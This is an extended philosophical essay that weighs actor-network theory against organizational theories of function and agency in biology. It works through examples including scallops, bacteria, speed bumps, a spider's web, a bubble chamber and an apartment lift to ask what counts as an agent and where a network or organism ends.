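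Some machines come closer to self-production. The oil pump in a car engine helps preserve the bearings by slowing their wear, but no part of the engine replaces the worn metal. A thermostat holds a temperature steady, a kind of self-regulation that organisms also show, but the steady temperature does not rebuild the thermostat. Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's components do not disintegrate when somebody takes the machine apart. Organs soon disintegrate outside a body because the body was continually renewing them.

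Varela and Maturana called such systems *allopoietic*. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a compendium of the school's terms, defines *allopoiesis* as the state of systems whose operation results in something other than the upkeep of their own organization. The cellar pump is allopoietic because it produces a dry cellar.

The test does not depend on what a system is made of. If someone built a machine whose parts made and repaired one another in a closed set, those parts would have functions in the same sense that a heart does. Mossio and Bich consider closure highly unlikely outside the living world, but that estimate of what exists or could come about does not follow from the definition.

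### Is the account about the past after all?

On this approach, a part has a function because it contributes to the system that maintains it, but some parts don't. A donkey's semen, for example, does nothing to keep the donkey alive. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues conceded that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual animal, and suggested that some larger self-maintaining system might give them one. Two years later Saborido and colleagues developed this suggestion, arguing that parent and offspring together form an "encompassing system" that outlasts the individual animal. Semen helps to maintain this larger system, which in turn produces more semen.

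In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016), Artiga and Martínez replied that this solution turns the organizational account into an etiological theory, the kind it was meant to replace. Etiological theories define a trait's function by its history. On both accounts, they argued, a particular donkey's semen has a function because earlier semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, which is why there is semen now.

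Artiga and Martínez draw three further consequences. First, what a particular donkey's semen can do becomes irrelevant to whether it has a function. Mossio and colleagues had criticized etiological theories for this, calling it epiphenomenalism. Second, no single discharge of semen helps to maintain itself, since all its effects are on the next generation. To complete the loop, the organizational theorist has to treat the semen of many generations of donkeys as one scattered object, which they call "outlandish". Third, the argument also applies to hearts, because donkey hearts help to maintain the line of donkeys, which produces new hearts. If the larger system determines the function of semen, they see no principled reason why it should not determine the function of hearts too.

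Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, agreed that their account is etiological in Wright's sense, since the effects of a trait help to explain why it is there. They denied that it looks to the past. In a real animal, they wrote, the heart helps to maintain the lungs, the lungs then help to maintain the heart, and the heart then helps the lungs again. This sequence of events becomes a circle only when the biologist treats the earlier and later heart as the same and leaves time out of the description. A trait has its function because of its place in the resulting network, which has no order in time. On this view, it takes time to observe that a system is closed, but a trait doesn't have to build up a history before it has a function.

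They likewise distinguished the donkeys' encompassing system from their lineage, even though the same animals make up both. A lineage is a series of parents and offspring, whereas the encompassing system is a pattern of dependence among constraints that repeats across generations. They accepted that semen from different generations counts as the same trait for this purpose, but left open whether that makes it one object or many objects of one kind.

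The reply works better for hearts than for semen. A physiologist can establish that a particular heart and pair of lungs keep each other going by studying one animal, without knowing anything about its ancestors. The two accounts of the heart's function are also different theories, because they disagree about some traits. Mossio and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that an etiological theorist still assigns a function to a trait that natural selection favored but that no longer does anything, while they would say only that it *had* one. They also assign a function to a new trait that already helps to maintain the body, before selection has acted on it.

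For semen the objection is harder to escape. Even if the description leaves out time, it is still drawn from several generations of donkeys. If this donkey's semen never fertilizes anything, its function rests entirely on what the semen of other donkeys did or will do. Mossio and Saborido can say that the pattern need not lie in the past, but they cannot say that the function depends on what this semen is doing, which was the advantage they had claimed over etiological theories.

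Artiga and Martínez also use history to explain the function of a prototype corkscrew, which exists because a designer wanted something to uncork bottles. On a purely historical theory, a heart and a cellar pump both get their functions from how they came to be there, and they differ only in the kind of history. Calling the heart's function intrinsic and the pump's extrinsic therefore requires appealing to the loop now running in the body.

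### Closure without a wall

Maturana and Varela required a boundary in space as well as self-production. Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure requires only that certain constraints depend on one another, and it doesn't mention space. The constraints in the closed set make up the system, and any other constraint that affects them belongs to the environment. This boundary separates what the system maintains from what it doesn't, and it may or may not coincide with a skin or a membrane.

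In a cell, closure very nearly requires a physical boundary, because, as Montévil and Mossio note, an unusually large number of the other constraints depend on the membrane. But the encompassing system of a donkey and its foal has no wall around it, and Mossio and Bich allow that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might be closed without producing an outer surface. Without a required boundary, closure is open to the objections that it fits too many systems and that the observer decides where it stops. A pump, by contrast, has a casing that separates its inside from its outside, but it didn't make the casing.

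A biologist who thinks that a living thing must build its own boundary has to add that requirement to closure. Montévil and Mossio allow this, because they hold that every organism is closed but not that every closed system is an organism. A cell that lost its membrane would soon stop being closed, because too much else in it depends on the membrane, but the definition of closure would allow a system that managed without one.

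## Is making a difference enough to be an agent?

Latour counts anything that makes a detectable difference as an actor. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who modeled simple behavior in computers and robots, wanted a much more demanding test. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they complained that their field used the word "agent" without settling what counts as one. Standard definitions described an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, or anything that pursues goals. But "perceive", "act" and "goal" need explaining as much as "agent" does, and nobody could use such definitions to decide whether moving around an arena is enough to make a small wheeled robot an agent.

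They started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They drew three conditions from it.

### Three conditions for agency

Their clearest case is a bacterium that swims toward food. *E. coli* swims by rotating filaments called flagella, and it changes direction when some of them reverse their rotation. If the concentration of food rises as it swims, the reversals become rarer, so it tends to keep going the same way. The bacterium detects only a succession of higher and lower concentrations and has no map of its surroundings, so only an observer sees a gradient in space.

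*Individuality* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium does so by producing and repairing its own chemistry and membrane, which is the kind of closure that organizational theorists describe. A volume of gas is bounded only by its container. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

*Interactional asymmetry* is the condition that the agent, and not only its surroundings, must be the source of their interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues found this condition the hardest to state. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, as the bacterium does when it turns its flagella. But a gliding bird relies on the wind for energy and steers with slight movements, and gliding still looks like something the bird does. They also considered a statistical criterion, that changes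 inside an agent regularly come before changes outside it. This criterion does not easily distinguish diving off a cliff from slipping off it, because the two falls are much alike apart from a split second at the edge.

They settled on the weaker idea of *modulation*: an agent changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions under which they interact, then:

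dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some interval T, where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third describes how the agent's state alters, during the interval T, some of the conditions, p, under which the two interact. No equation gives the environment a similar role. For example, the diver's leg muscles end her contact with the rock and put her into free fall, and the bacterium alters how often its flagella reverse.

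*Normativity* is the condition that the agent must regulate the interaction by a standard of its own that it can fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, so they satisfy individuality and interactional asymmetry, but they serve no goal of hers and nobody calls them her actions. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by its own standard, because it will starve, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. A system's standard can also be met without the system doing anything. When a mother cat warms her kitten, she keeps its temperature where the kitten needs it, but the kitten does not act.

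Under the full definition, a system is an agent in a particular interaction if it is a self-sustaining network of processes and modulates that interaction in a way that helps sustain some of those processes. The same cell can therefore be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane. The system does not have to be alive. Its processes might be patterns of brain activity or social habits, provided that they sustain one another.

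Even the bacterium is a less secure example than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that its swimming depends on its metabolism. They add in a note that the whole system must do the regulating, because a subsystem that follows a fixed rule is more like an outside constraint. The biologist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its sensors evidently respond to certain molecules whether or not the cell benefits. Swimming up a gradient usually feeds the cell, so ordinary *E. coli* meets the definition, but it may not meet the stricter version in the note. Barandiaran and colleagues leave reflexes, which raise the same difficulty, as an open problem.

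### A speed bump and a scallop

A speed bump is an actor by Latour's test because it makes drivers brake, which anyone can check by comparing the road before and after the town installed it. It fails the other three conditions. First, road engineers decided where the bump ends and the road begins, and the asphalt does not repair itself. Second, the bump presents the same shape to every car. Third, when traffic wears it flat, the standard it no longer meets is the town council's, because the bump has none of its own.

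Suppose the engineers built a speed bump that sank into the road for drivers under the speed limit. The bump would change its own interaction with cars, which is something like modulation. But the standard for when it sinks would still be the speed limit, and sinking at the right moments would do nothing to keep the bump in existence.

Whether the scallop is an agent depends on what it is doing. A larva that attaches itself to a collector with a thread it has made changes its relation to the moving water in a way that helps it survive, so there is a good case for calling it an agent in that interaction. A larva that the tide sweeps past the collector is more like the cell that water seeps into.

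In Callon's story, the scallops counted most as actors in the years when the collectors came up empty. If currents carried the larvae off, as the researchers suspected, their absence upset the plan, but they did nothing that Barandiaran and colleagues would call an action. The grown scallops in the reserve are an even plainer case. They made a large difference while only lying on the seabed, because their Christmas price drew the fishermen in.

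Latour asks whose course of action changed, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues ask where the change came from. A historian of the scallop project can hardly do without an answer to Latour's question. A biologist who wants to know whether larvae select where they settle has to answer Barandiaran and colleagues' question, and Callon's interviews and meeting records contain almost nothing that would help her.

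### The ant and the spider

The anthropologist Tim Ingold put his objection to actor-network theory (ANT) into a fable, "When ANT Meets SPIDER", first published in 2008 and reprinted in revised form in *Being Alive* (Ingold, 2011). The ant speaks for actor-network theory, and the spider for Ingold's own view that "Skilled Practice Involves Developmentally Embodied Responsiveness".

The ant describes his colony as a network in which each ant, or "act-ant", is a node. The power to make things happen is spread throughout the network, which also includes pine needles, larvae and the aphids that ants lick for honeydew. He nearly died in a web on his mating flight, and he reasons that a hybrid of spider and web caught him, with the help of the twigs and grass stems that held the web up.

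The spider thinks the ant has misunderstood what a relation is. In the ant's network, a relation connects one thing to another and has no material of its own. The spider's threads are made from her own body, and she lays them down as she moves about. She feels them vibrate when a fly lands, and she runs along them to fetch it. The threads are the lines along which she perceives and acts. They make it possible for her to meet a fly, but they do not connect her to it, because they were in place before it arrived. She calls the wider tangle of such lines, which includes the stems and roots of plants, a *meshwork*.

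Two butterflies are dancing overhead, and the ant remarks that they interact as ants do. The spider asks him about the air. Butterflies fly on currents that their own wings help to stir up, but she sees no sense in counting the air as another dancer, because it is the medium they fly in. She likewise regards her web as a condition of her agency and not as an agent.

Ingold's ant asks how many legs something needs to count as an agent, and calls for a principle of symmetry between ants and non-ants. His spider replies that "non-ant" puts a grain of sand in the same category as an aphid, which may weigh the same but has a nervous system. A leaf and a spider both tremble in the breeze, but the spider's movements are also movements of attention, which she continually adjusts to what she feels. For Ingold, a movement is an action when it is closely coupled with perception in this way. Action takes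 skill, and skill develops as a body grows in its surroundings, so a thing that neither grows nor perceives cannot be skilled. An analyst can trace the effects of the spider's run through every thread of the web, but on this view the skill belongs to the spider and cannot be distributed among the threads.

Ingold's argument is a stronger objection to the picture of a network than to Latour's test. The air passes that test, because without it the butterflies could not fly, and the web passes too. The spider does not deny that both are necessary, but she denies that being necessary for an action makes something a party to it. Latour's test does not draw that distinction, and the omission matters for some purposes. The spider can detect and repair a broken thread, while a thread does nothing about a spider's lost leg, so anyone predicting what will happen next has to know which of them makes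 repairs.

The ant defends actor-network theory poorly, however. Actor-network theorists don't have to hold that action is spread evenly, and Latour allows many degrees between causing something and doing nothing. Bråten's *Ant, spider and DNA* adds a strand of DNA to the conversation, which complains that both animals overlook beings they cannot see. The complaint has some force against the spider. Young orb weavers spin working webs without having watched another spider do it, so attentive practice cannot be the only source of the skill. Ingold would presumably answer that growth includes more than practice, though his fable doesn't explain how.

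### Acting on plans

Ingold's spider also overhears a human philosopher who believes that to act is to carry out what a mind has worked out beforehand. This reminds her of the centipede that starved because, once somebody asked how it coordinated its legs, it could no longer move them. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science otherwise sympathetic to actor-network theory, thinks that looking ahead marks a difference between people and things. In his article *The Mangle of Practice* (1993), he accepts that instruments and machines have agency, since they do things in the material world that scientists cannot foresee. But people set goals that refer to things that don't yet exist, and then try to bring them about. He sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do the same.

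His main case is the physicist Donald Glaser, who in the early 1950s wanted to study the rare "strange particles" found in cosmic rays. The detectors of the day, cloud chambers, contained vapor. A denser target would produce more events, so Glaser looked for a liquid or solid that would show the particles' tracks. After several failed attempts, he built the first working bubble chambers in 1952. In a bubble chamber, tiny bubbles form along a particle's path through superheated liquid.

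Cosmic rays arrive at unpredictable times, so he next tried using an electronic detector to set off the chamber when one passed. The chamber recorded no tracks. He tried a series of other triggers, including the sound of the liquid starting to boil, and none of them worked. He concluded that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted. He then gave up on cosmic rays and took his chamber to the particle accelerators, where particles come in bunches at known times. He had hoped to avoid the "factory environment" of those laboratories.

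Pickering calls this alternation of obstacle and adjustment the *mangle*, after the machine that wrings out washing. Both the chamber and Glaser's goal changed. Intentions therefore cannot be a fixed starting point for explaining the rest, and they do not put people in charge. But the story makes no sense without them, because a failed trigger is an obstacle only to somebody who wants tracks. Pickering adds that Latour relies on intentions too, since his account of how one actor translates another's interests seems to apply only when both are people with intentions.

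Pickering broke the symmetry at this one point but did not go on to defend human uniqueness. Twenty years later, Pickering (2013) still listed rocks, cats and bubble chambers among the agents and objected to scholars who dwell on what is special about people. In *New Ontologies*, Pickering describes the world as a "dance of agency", the phrase that Ingold's ant uses for the butterflies.

Critics of the thin notion of agency disagree about where to draw the line. Pickering groups microbes with quarks and machine tools, as things whose performances have no intentions behind them. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a microbe as the model agent. Ingold's spider bases her case for agency on a nervous system, which bacteria lack, and denies that action requires forethought. An actor-network theorist could fairly say that each critic judges everything else against one kind of agent, whether a cell,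 an animal or a physicist.

### What actor-network theorists can reply

Actor-network theorists can accept that Glaser could plan and his chamber could not, but they object to starting from that difference. Latour wrote in 1999 that the original idea was to bypass the debate between agency and social structure, not to take a side in it or even resolve it. An analyst who begins by sorting people and things into planners and equipment may never ask what made Glaser able to plan as he did. He had worked with cloud chambers as a graduate student, he had a post at the University of Michigan, and other physicists had already discovered the particles he wanted more of.

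This is good advice, and Barandiaran and colleagues in a sense follow it. They try to show from the way a bacterium is organized that it is a source of activity, rather than assuming that it is. The two schools disagree about where to look for the source. Tracing Glaser's connections can explain why he planned a bubble chamber and not something else, but not why he made plans and the chamber didn't, since both were in the same network.

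Another reply is that the critics are attacking a claim nobody made. In the minimal sense that Sayes describes, calling a speed bump an actor implies nothing about skill or intentions. This usage goes back to at least 1841, when the philosopher William Whewell, whom Pickering cites, wrote that men, horses, water, wind and steam were all "agencies" that could perform the same work. In this sense the theorists are plainly right that things act, but hardly anyone disagrees. Their vocabulary also makes the minimal sense hard to keep in mind. Callon uses "negotiation" and "dissidence" for his scallops, words that ordinarily describe beings that could have agreed.

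Callon and Law gave a bolder reply in *Agency and the Hybrid Collectif* (1995). They argued that the agent is always a *hybrid collectif*, the arrangement of people, texts and devices that produces an action, and that observers then credit the action to one part of it, usually a person. On this view, neither Glaser nor the chamber had any agency apart from the arrangement, so it is a mistake to ask which of them had it.

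Barandiaran and colleagues need not reject this outright, since their definition doesn't require an agent to be a single organism. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* compares their definition with the intention-based one from analytic philosophy, and argues that only theirs can show that groups, or people combined with machines, are autonomous agents in their own right. A laboratory that uses its results to win the grants that pay for its staff and instruments might qualify, if it also adjusts its dealings with funders to keep itself running. Glaser's chamber and its triggers would not, because each trigger lasted only until he replaced it and nothing in the arrangement kept the rest going. Callon and Law would count both, because their definition leaves out whether a collective that produces an effect has any stake in its own survival.

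### Degrees of agency

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed three levels of agency instead of a yes-or-no answer. The levels apply to people and machines alike. At the lowest level, something brings about a change. At the middle level, it could also have behaved differently. At the highest, observers can explain its behavior by intentions. The analyst determines case by case which level a performance reaches, so a person carrying out a routine may rank no higher than a machine.

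A speed bump belongs at the lowest level, the bump that sinks for slow drivers arguably at the middle one, and Glaser at the highest. The scheme keeps what is useful in generalized symmetry, because the analyst asks the same questions about every person and thing. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, it also records the difference that Pickering insisted on.

The bacterium fits the scale less well. It can reverse its flagella or not, so it seems to belong at the middle level with the sinking bump. But the bacterium will die if it keeps steering badly, while the bump will last as long as the road whatever it does. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer grade performances, so two things can reach the same level even if only one of them depends on the outcome. Readers who care about how work is divided between people and machines may not need that distinction, but organizational theorists think it is the one that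 matters.

### What is left without the word "agent"

Dropping the disputed word is one way to see how much of a dispute is verbal. Without using "agent", everyone in this dispute can agree that the speed bump slows cars, that the bacterium regulates its swimming and starves if it does so badly, that the spider feels her way along the threads, and that Glaser pursued a goal and changed it. To that extent, they are arguing over which of these things deserves to be called an agent.

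McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or something that people only ascribe to them. Latour defines an actant as whatever others grant to be the source of an action. Barandiaran and colleagues think that agency cannot always depend on being granted by others. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer draws a boundary around it, then the observer must also be an individual, and someone else must have drawn that observer's boundary. This regress ends only if some systems draw their own boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

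An actor-network theorist can reply that actors may grant one another their standing, with none of them coming first. That avoids the regress, and it describes well how a town council or a scientific specialty comes to exist. It is much less plausible for bacteria, which were rebuilding their membranes billions of years before there was anyone to grant them standing. The theorist could say that food molecules and predators granted it, but then "granting" would mean only interacting, and it would not explain why the membrane holds together.

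Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeler often chooses whether to treat a change as modulation or as part of the ordinary interaction. They would like a definition that anyone could apply almost automatically to a set of unlabeled variables, but they do not have one. An observer therefore still helps decide which interactions count as the system's own doing, though the observer has much less say over whether a cell survives when it stops repairing itself.

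Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, goes further and argues that such systems are the basis of a distinct form of causality, in which actions take the place of events and norms the place of laws. A reader can doubt this and still accept the more modest claim on which the two sides conflict, that some things set their own limits and standards of success, whatever anyone else makes of them. A researcher who uses actor-network theory only as a method can accept that claim and still describe bacteria and speed bumps in the same words, but one who holds that things are nothing but the effects of their networks has to deny it.

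## Where does an actor end?

An actor-network theorist explaining why a cellar is dry begins with the pump, then adds the householder who replaces its seals, the factory that built it and the power station that supplies its electricity. Next come the bank that finances the factory and the gas field that fuels the power station. Each makes a detectable difference and so passes Latour's test for an actor, but the test does not specify where to stop. The theorist can also look inside the pump, moving from its motor to the motor's copper windings and the mine that supplied the copper.

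Organizational theorists seem better placed to say where an actor ends, since they hold that a living thing draws its own boundary. But they disagree about where that boundary lies, and critics doubt that the organism determines it independently of the biologist.

### Convergence, saturation and ownership

Callon's answer relies on *convergence*, the degree to which each actor's activity fits easily with what the others do. This is a core notion in his *Redes tecno-económicas e irreversibilidad*. Stalder quotes Callon's rule that an element lies outside a network if tracing its links to the members significantly lowers the network's convergence.

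Callon's rule suits a network whose members work well together. In November 1974 the scallop researchers, their colleagues and the fishermen's delegates all followed the same plan, and a rival laboratory with another plan would have fallen outside the network. But Callon gives no threshold for "significantly", and his rule includes or excludes actors by how well they fit with the others. The fishermen who dredged the reserve at Christmas fitted badly, so the rule places them outside the network, even though they are needed to explain its collapse.

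Latour considers a description finished when it is *saturated*, meaning that the explanation has emerged from it and the analyst need not look for further causes outside the network. If the explanation has not emerged, something is missing from the description. Stalder also cites a remark by Wiebe Bijker and John Law that any such limit rests on a bet that some things matter more than others for certain purposes. He concludes that the theory leaves the question of where an actor ends to be settled in each empirical study.

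Letting the analyst decide where a network ends is no great defect in a method, since every historian has to end the book somewhere. It becomes one if the network is supposed to *be* the actor. An analyst who asks why the cellar is dry will stop tracing the network sooner than one who asks why this householder could afford a pump, so the size of the actor would depend on the analyst's question.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (2011) grants that networks have no limit in theory and that an analyst can always find more networks inside any one. But she argues in *Cortando a Rede*, the Portuguese translation of her 1996 essay "Cutting the Network", that people do limit networks in their dealings with one another, mainly through ownership.

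In 1987 a Californian company discovered the hepatitis C virus, and it later patented a blood test for it. Researchers had already been investigating the disease for twelve years, and the test used a standard method. The company added the virus's genetic sequence. Its patent counsel claimed only that the company had done the part of the research that solved the problem. In another case, forty people signed a scientific article, but only six appeared on the patent application. The other thirty-four had helped to produce the knowledge but had no share in the patent rights.

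A patent like this cuts a chain of colleagues by recognizing only some of those who might have made a claim. Strathern thinks ownership also cuts the mixed networks of people and things that interest Latour, by turning one into a single object that someone can own. Her example is John Moore, who sued unsuccessfully over a cell line that researchers had grown from tissue removed during his surgery. The cells counted as an invention because the researchers' ingenuity had altered them, and the tissue, science and laboratory techniques became a single object with an owner.

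Other claims can also cut a network. Strathern describes a Cameroonian businessman and family head whose people think of him as the living savings bank of his descent group. Because he has to keep its wealth together, he can refuse money to close relatives and still keep their support. The 'Are'are of the Solomon Islands end a funeral with a series of exchanges in which the mourners turn taro and pigs into shell money. They call this a "stop", and it settles the dead person's debts. Shell money can also end a run of revenge killings.

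Strathern's answer follows actor-network theory's own rules better than Callon's or Latour's does, since the analyst reports a boundary that the participants drew and are bound by. But people make each cut for a purpose, so her account explains how networks come to have ends without giving any network a single end of its own. The patent determines who collects the fees, but the blood test still depends on the work of people whom the patent leaves out. One party may own a pump, another may hold its design rights and a third may be responsible for its safety, and their claims need not cover the same things.

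### Borrowing a border from biology

Stalder looked to systems theory for a general rule for where a network ends. He rejected the approach of the historian Thomas Hughes, whose work on electric power systems sets the limits of a technical system at the edge of its central control, because an actor-network may have no center. He preferred Maturana and Varela's idea that a system makes and maintains its own border. He proposed that a network includes every element that helps to achieve and maintain its objectives. Anything else that affects the network is part of its environment, and can affect it only through a member that translates the influence into the network's own terms.

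Such a border need not be a surface. Stalder's examples include a company that remains one entity with offices all over the world, and a doctor who stays within the hospital system as long as she carries her beeper. The border would also limit what outsiders can do. Soil can affect how tall an oak grows from an acorn, but it can't make the acorn grow into a pine.

However, the proposal leaves out part of the idea it borrows. In a cell, the membrane and the chemistry maintain each other, but Stalder's rule counts anything that helps the network as a member, whether or not the network helps sustain it. By that rule, oxygen would be part of the animal that breathes it, which Mossio and colleagues deny. The rule would also put the power station and the gas field back inside the cellar pump's network, so it does not end the trail of connections as intended.

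Stalder also needs to know what a network's objectives are. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself dies, which gives an observer some reason to treat staying alive as its goal. In St Brieuc Bay, the researchers wanted knowledge and a restocked bay, the delegates wanted a fishery, and the fishermen wanted a good Christmas. Choosing one of these as the network's objective also determines who belonged to it. Stalder accepts that an observer defines the system at the outset, so the network produces less of its own border than his comparison with a cell suggests.

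A network bounded in this way keeps generalized symmetry, because Stalder asks the same question of the doctor and the beeper, but it conflicts with Latour's statement that a network has no outside. A researcher who uses actor-network theory as a method can still look for Stalder's border, since some networks do keep intruders out. The border is incompatible with the view that things are only what their connections make them, because it separates connections that constitute the network from connections that merely affect it.

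### Does a living thing stop at its skin?

The same separation causes trouble in biology once theorists define the organism by its working network instead of its surface. *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (Virgo, 2019) identifies the organism with a network of processes that is distinct from the body and extends beyond it. The body is a biological solution to the network's problem of staying separate from its surroundings and from other organisms, and of remaining this particular individual. On this view, a membrane marks off a living thing in space but does not determine which processes belong to it.

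Some water insects, for example, breathe underwater from a film or bubble of air held against the body by fine hairs. As they use up the oxygen, more diffuses in from the water, and many of them go to the surface to renew the supply. The air is outside the insect's body, but it channels oxygen to the breathing pores for much longer than any one breath takes, and the insect both depends on it and maintains it. By the test of mutual dependence, the air is therefore part of the living system. The pond is not, because the insect does not maintain it. An extended organism therefore need not spread as widely as an actor-network, since it ends where dependence is no longer mutual.

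Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, concede that the original theory gives the extended reading some support, but think this reading mistakes what Maturana and Varela meant by defining living beings as autopoietic. They attribute the mistake to the original formulation being too disembodied, and offer a more embodied one. Kliska and Nehaniv (2024), in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, reopen the prior question of whether self-production strictly needs a spatial boundary.

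Much of this is a choice about how to use the word "organism". Both sides can agree that the insect drowns without its air and that no part of the air is alive. They differ over whether the individual is the body bounded by the skin or the loop of processes. The skin is easier to find and distinguishes one insect from its neighbor, but the loop explains more about what keeps the insect alive. Either way, the biologist has to decide something that the facts about the insect don't determine.

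### How many constraints does a flame have?

Closure of constraints appears to avoid this choice because its definition does not mention space. But investigators must first identify the constraints, and critics argue that they can redescribe the constraints' number and relations in ways that may be arbitrary. For example, Mossio and colleagues denied that the parts of a candle flame have functions, but the critics say a more detailed description can make the flame closed.

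One such description has two constraints. The first is the hot zone around the wick, which heats the nearby air in much the same way from moment to moment and so sustains a rising current. The second is that current, which persists while the gas in it changes. It draws in fresh oxygen and keeps the hot zone in its usual shape. The two constraints maintain each other, and both last longer than the processes they channel.

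An organizational theorist may object that the zone and the current are two names for one flame. This can be checked in orbit, where hot gas does not rise and a candle burns with a small, round, dim flame that oxygen reaches by diffusion. The hot zone can therefore exist without the current, but not in the form it has on Earth. This supports the critics about the flame but counts against their broader conclusion, because the investigator's choice to look for two constraints did not determine whether removing one would change the other.

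The critics' other case concerns the requirement that members of a closed set depend on one another *directly*, through the last process to shape a feature. Some enzymes work only after the molecule they act on binds to them and changes their shape. The molecule itself stays the same during this change, so it is a constraint on it. If the cell gets the molecule from outside, the last thing to shape the working enzyme is something the cell did not make, and the enzyme seems to fall out of the closed set and lose its function. Dropping the word "directly" keeps the enzyme in the set, but it also admits any feature of the surroundings that the cell helps to maintain and that benefits the cell in return, however indirectly.

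A theorist could reply that ribosomes directly shape another feature the enzyme needs, its chain of amino acids. That is probably right, but someone must then decide which features count, and the definition was supposed to spare biologists such decisions. The observer still helps draw the boundary, though less than under Latour's rule of saturation, where the analyst's question largely determines it.

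### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson objects that the organizational account assigns functions too liberally. He imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that persists because it knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it, yet nobody thinks knocking out scientists is the function of the gas. His more troubling case is panic disorder, in which each attack leaves a person more nervous and so makes the next attack more likely. The attacks therefore help to maintain the condition that produces them. If contributing to its own persistence is enough to give something a function, panic attacks have one, though most people would call the disorder a malfunction.

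Garson works with a simplified version of the account, in which a trait has a function if its effect helps the trait persist or multiply. Mossio and his colleagues also require closure, which they distinguish from a mere cycle, such as billiard balls that knock into one another forever on a frictionless table. The collisions keep the balls moving but do not make or repair them. The gas leak also lacks closure, since the unconscious scientists leave the hole alone and the gas does nothing to renew the pipe.

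For panic disorder, organizational theorists can point to the rest of the body. The brain regulates the heart and adrenal glands, and in an attack it signals danger when there is none, so it fails at its task within the whole person. Montévil and Mossio add that a set of constraints is not closed if it belongs to a larger closed system. The panic loop is then only part of a body, and its parts get their functions from what they do for the body. This reply works only for someone who has already found the body's limits, because under the rule only the largest closed system counts as closed.

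Another defense is that closure is very general, but that this is not a fault. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise all at once. On this reading, closure of constraints is a theoretical model that gives up precision, so it is better judged by whether it helps biologists build more specific models than by whether odd cases fit it. The cancer researcher Ana Soto and Montévil used it for breast cells growing in a three-dimensional culture. The cells pull on one another and rearrange the fibers around them, and the fibers then affect where other cells go. Researchers can add or remove constraints in the dish and see how the tissue changes.

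This is a good defense of closure as a laboratory tool, but it helps less with the question of where an organism ends. Montévil and Mossio themselves call a complete list of an organism's constraints a theoretical horizon and say that any actual description of closure is partial. A biologist who judges closure only by its usefulness is somewhat closer to the actor-network theorist who treats "things are actors" as advice. She still has the advantage that her model can turn out to be wrong about which parts depend on which.

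### A lift and the people who keep it running

An invented example, taken from neither school, lets us compare all these criteria. A six-story apartment building has a passenger lift. A mechanic visits it and forty other lifts every month, and a manufacturer in another city supplies brake linings and door rollers. The owner of the building pays them both out of the rents, and tenants on the upper floors pay more than they would without the lift. Stalder quotes Latour's observation that the more automatic a device becomes, the more people have to accompany it, and this lift, which has no operator, still needs several people to keep it running.

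Under Latour's rule, where an actor ends depends on what has to be explained. If the lift stood idle for nine days in March, an account of the stoppage might need the worn roller, the manufacturer's empty shelf and a late order, but could leave out the tenants. An account of why the lift exists at all would have to include them.

Callon's rule would include the mechanic, the manufacturer and the owner, whose work fits together through part numbers and invoices. If the tenants are withholding rent over the nine days, adding them lowers the convergence, so the rule excludes them even though their rent pays for the repairs. When the dispute ends, it includes them again, although the lift has not changed.

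Strathern would look for claims of ownership. The owner has title to the lift, the manufacturer may hold rights in the control software, and the mechanic owns his tools. If the brake failed and hurt somebody, a court would cut the network again to decide who was liable.

Under Stalder's rule, everyone who helps keep the lift running is part of the network, including the tenants and the electricity company. A vandal who jams the doors belongs to the environment and affects the network only when somebody calls the mechanic.

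For the organizational theorist, the lift on its own is no more closed than the cellar pump. Its rails constrain the car's path, but nothing in the lift replaces a rail. The whole arrangement, including the mechanic and the manufacturer, is harder to judge, because Mossio and colleagues treat living systems as the most typical case of closure, which leaves room for others. But if the owner scrapped the lift, the mechanic would lose one of his 41 customers and keep his skill and tools, and the manufacturer would hardly be affected. Like oxygen for an animal, the mechanic and the manufacturer are necessary to the lift but not maintained by it.

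The lift, the owner's title to the building and the service contract form a tighter ring. The owner has a large mortgage and can meet the payments only because the lift keeps up the rents on the upper floors. The payments preserve her title, the title allows her to renew the service contract, and the contract keeps the lift in repair. Each member depends on another and supports another, while money flows through them much as food flows through a body. A strict theorist may object that the links are too indirect, since leases and a bank stand between the lift and the title, and may then try adding these to the ring. The arrangement is then at least arguably closed, even though the lift is not.

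Garson could add the landlady's ring to his list of things that closure should not cover. The rule that only the largest closed system counts also implies, implausibly, that the owner's living body would stop being closed in its own right if she were part of a larger closed system. Theorists can avoid this by making her legal title, rather than her heart and lungs, the member of the ring. They can also use Montévil and Mossio's idea of a *tendency to closure*, which comes in degrees and may differ from one level to another. The owner's body would then rank very high and the arrangement of lift, title and contract much lower.

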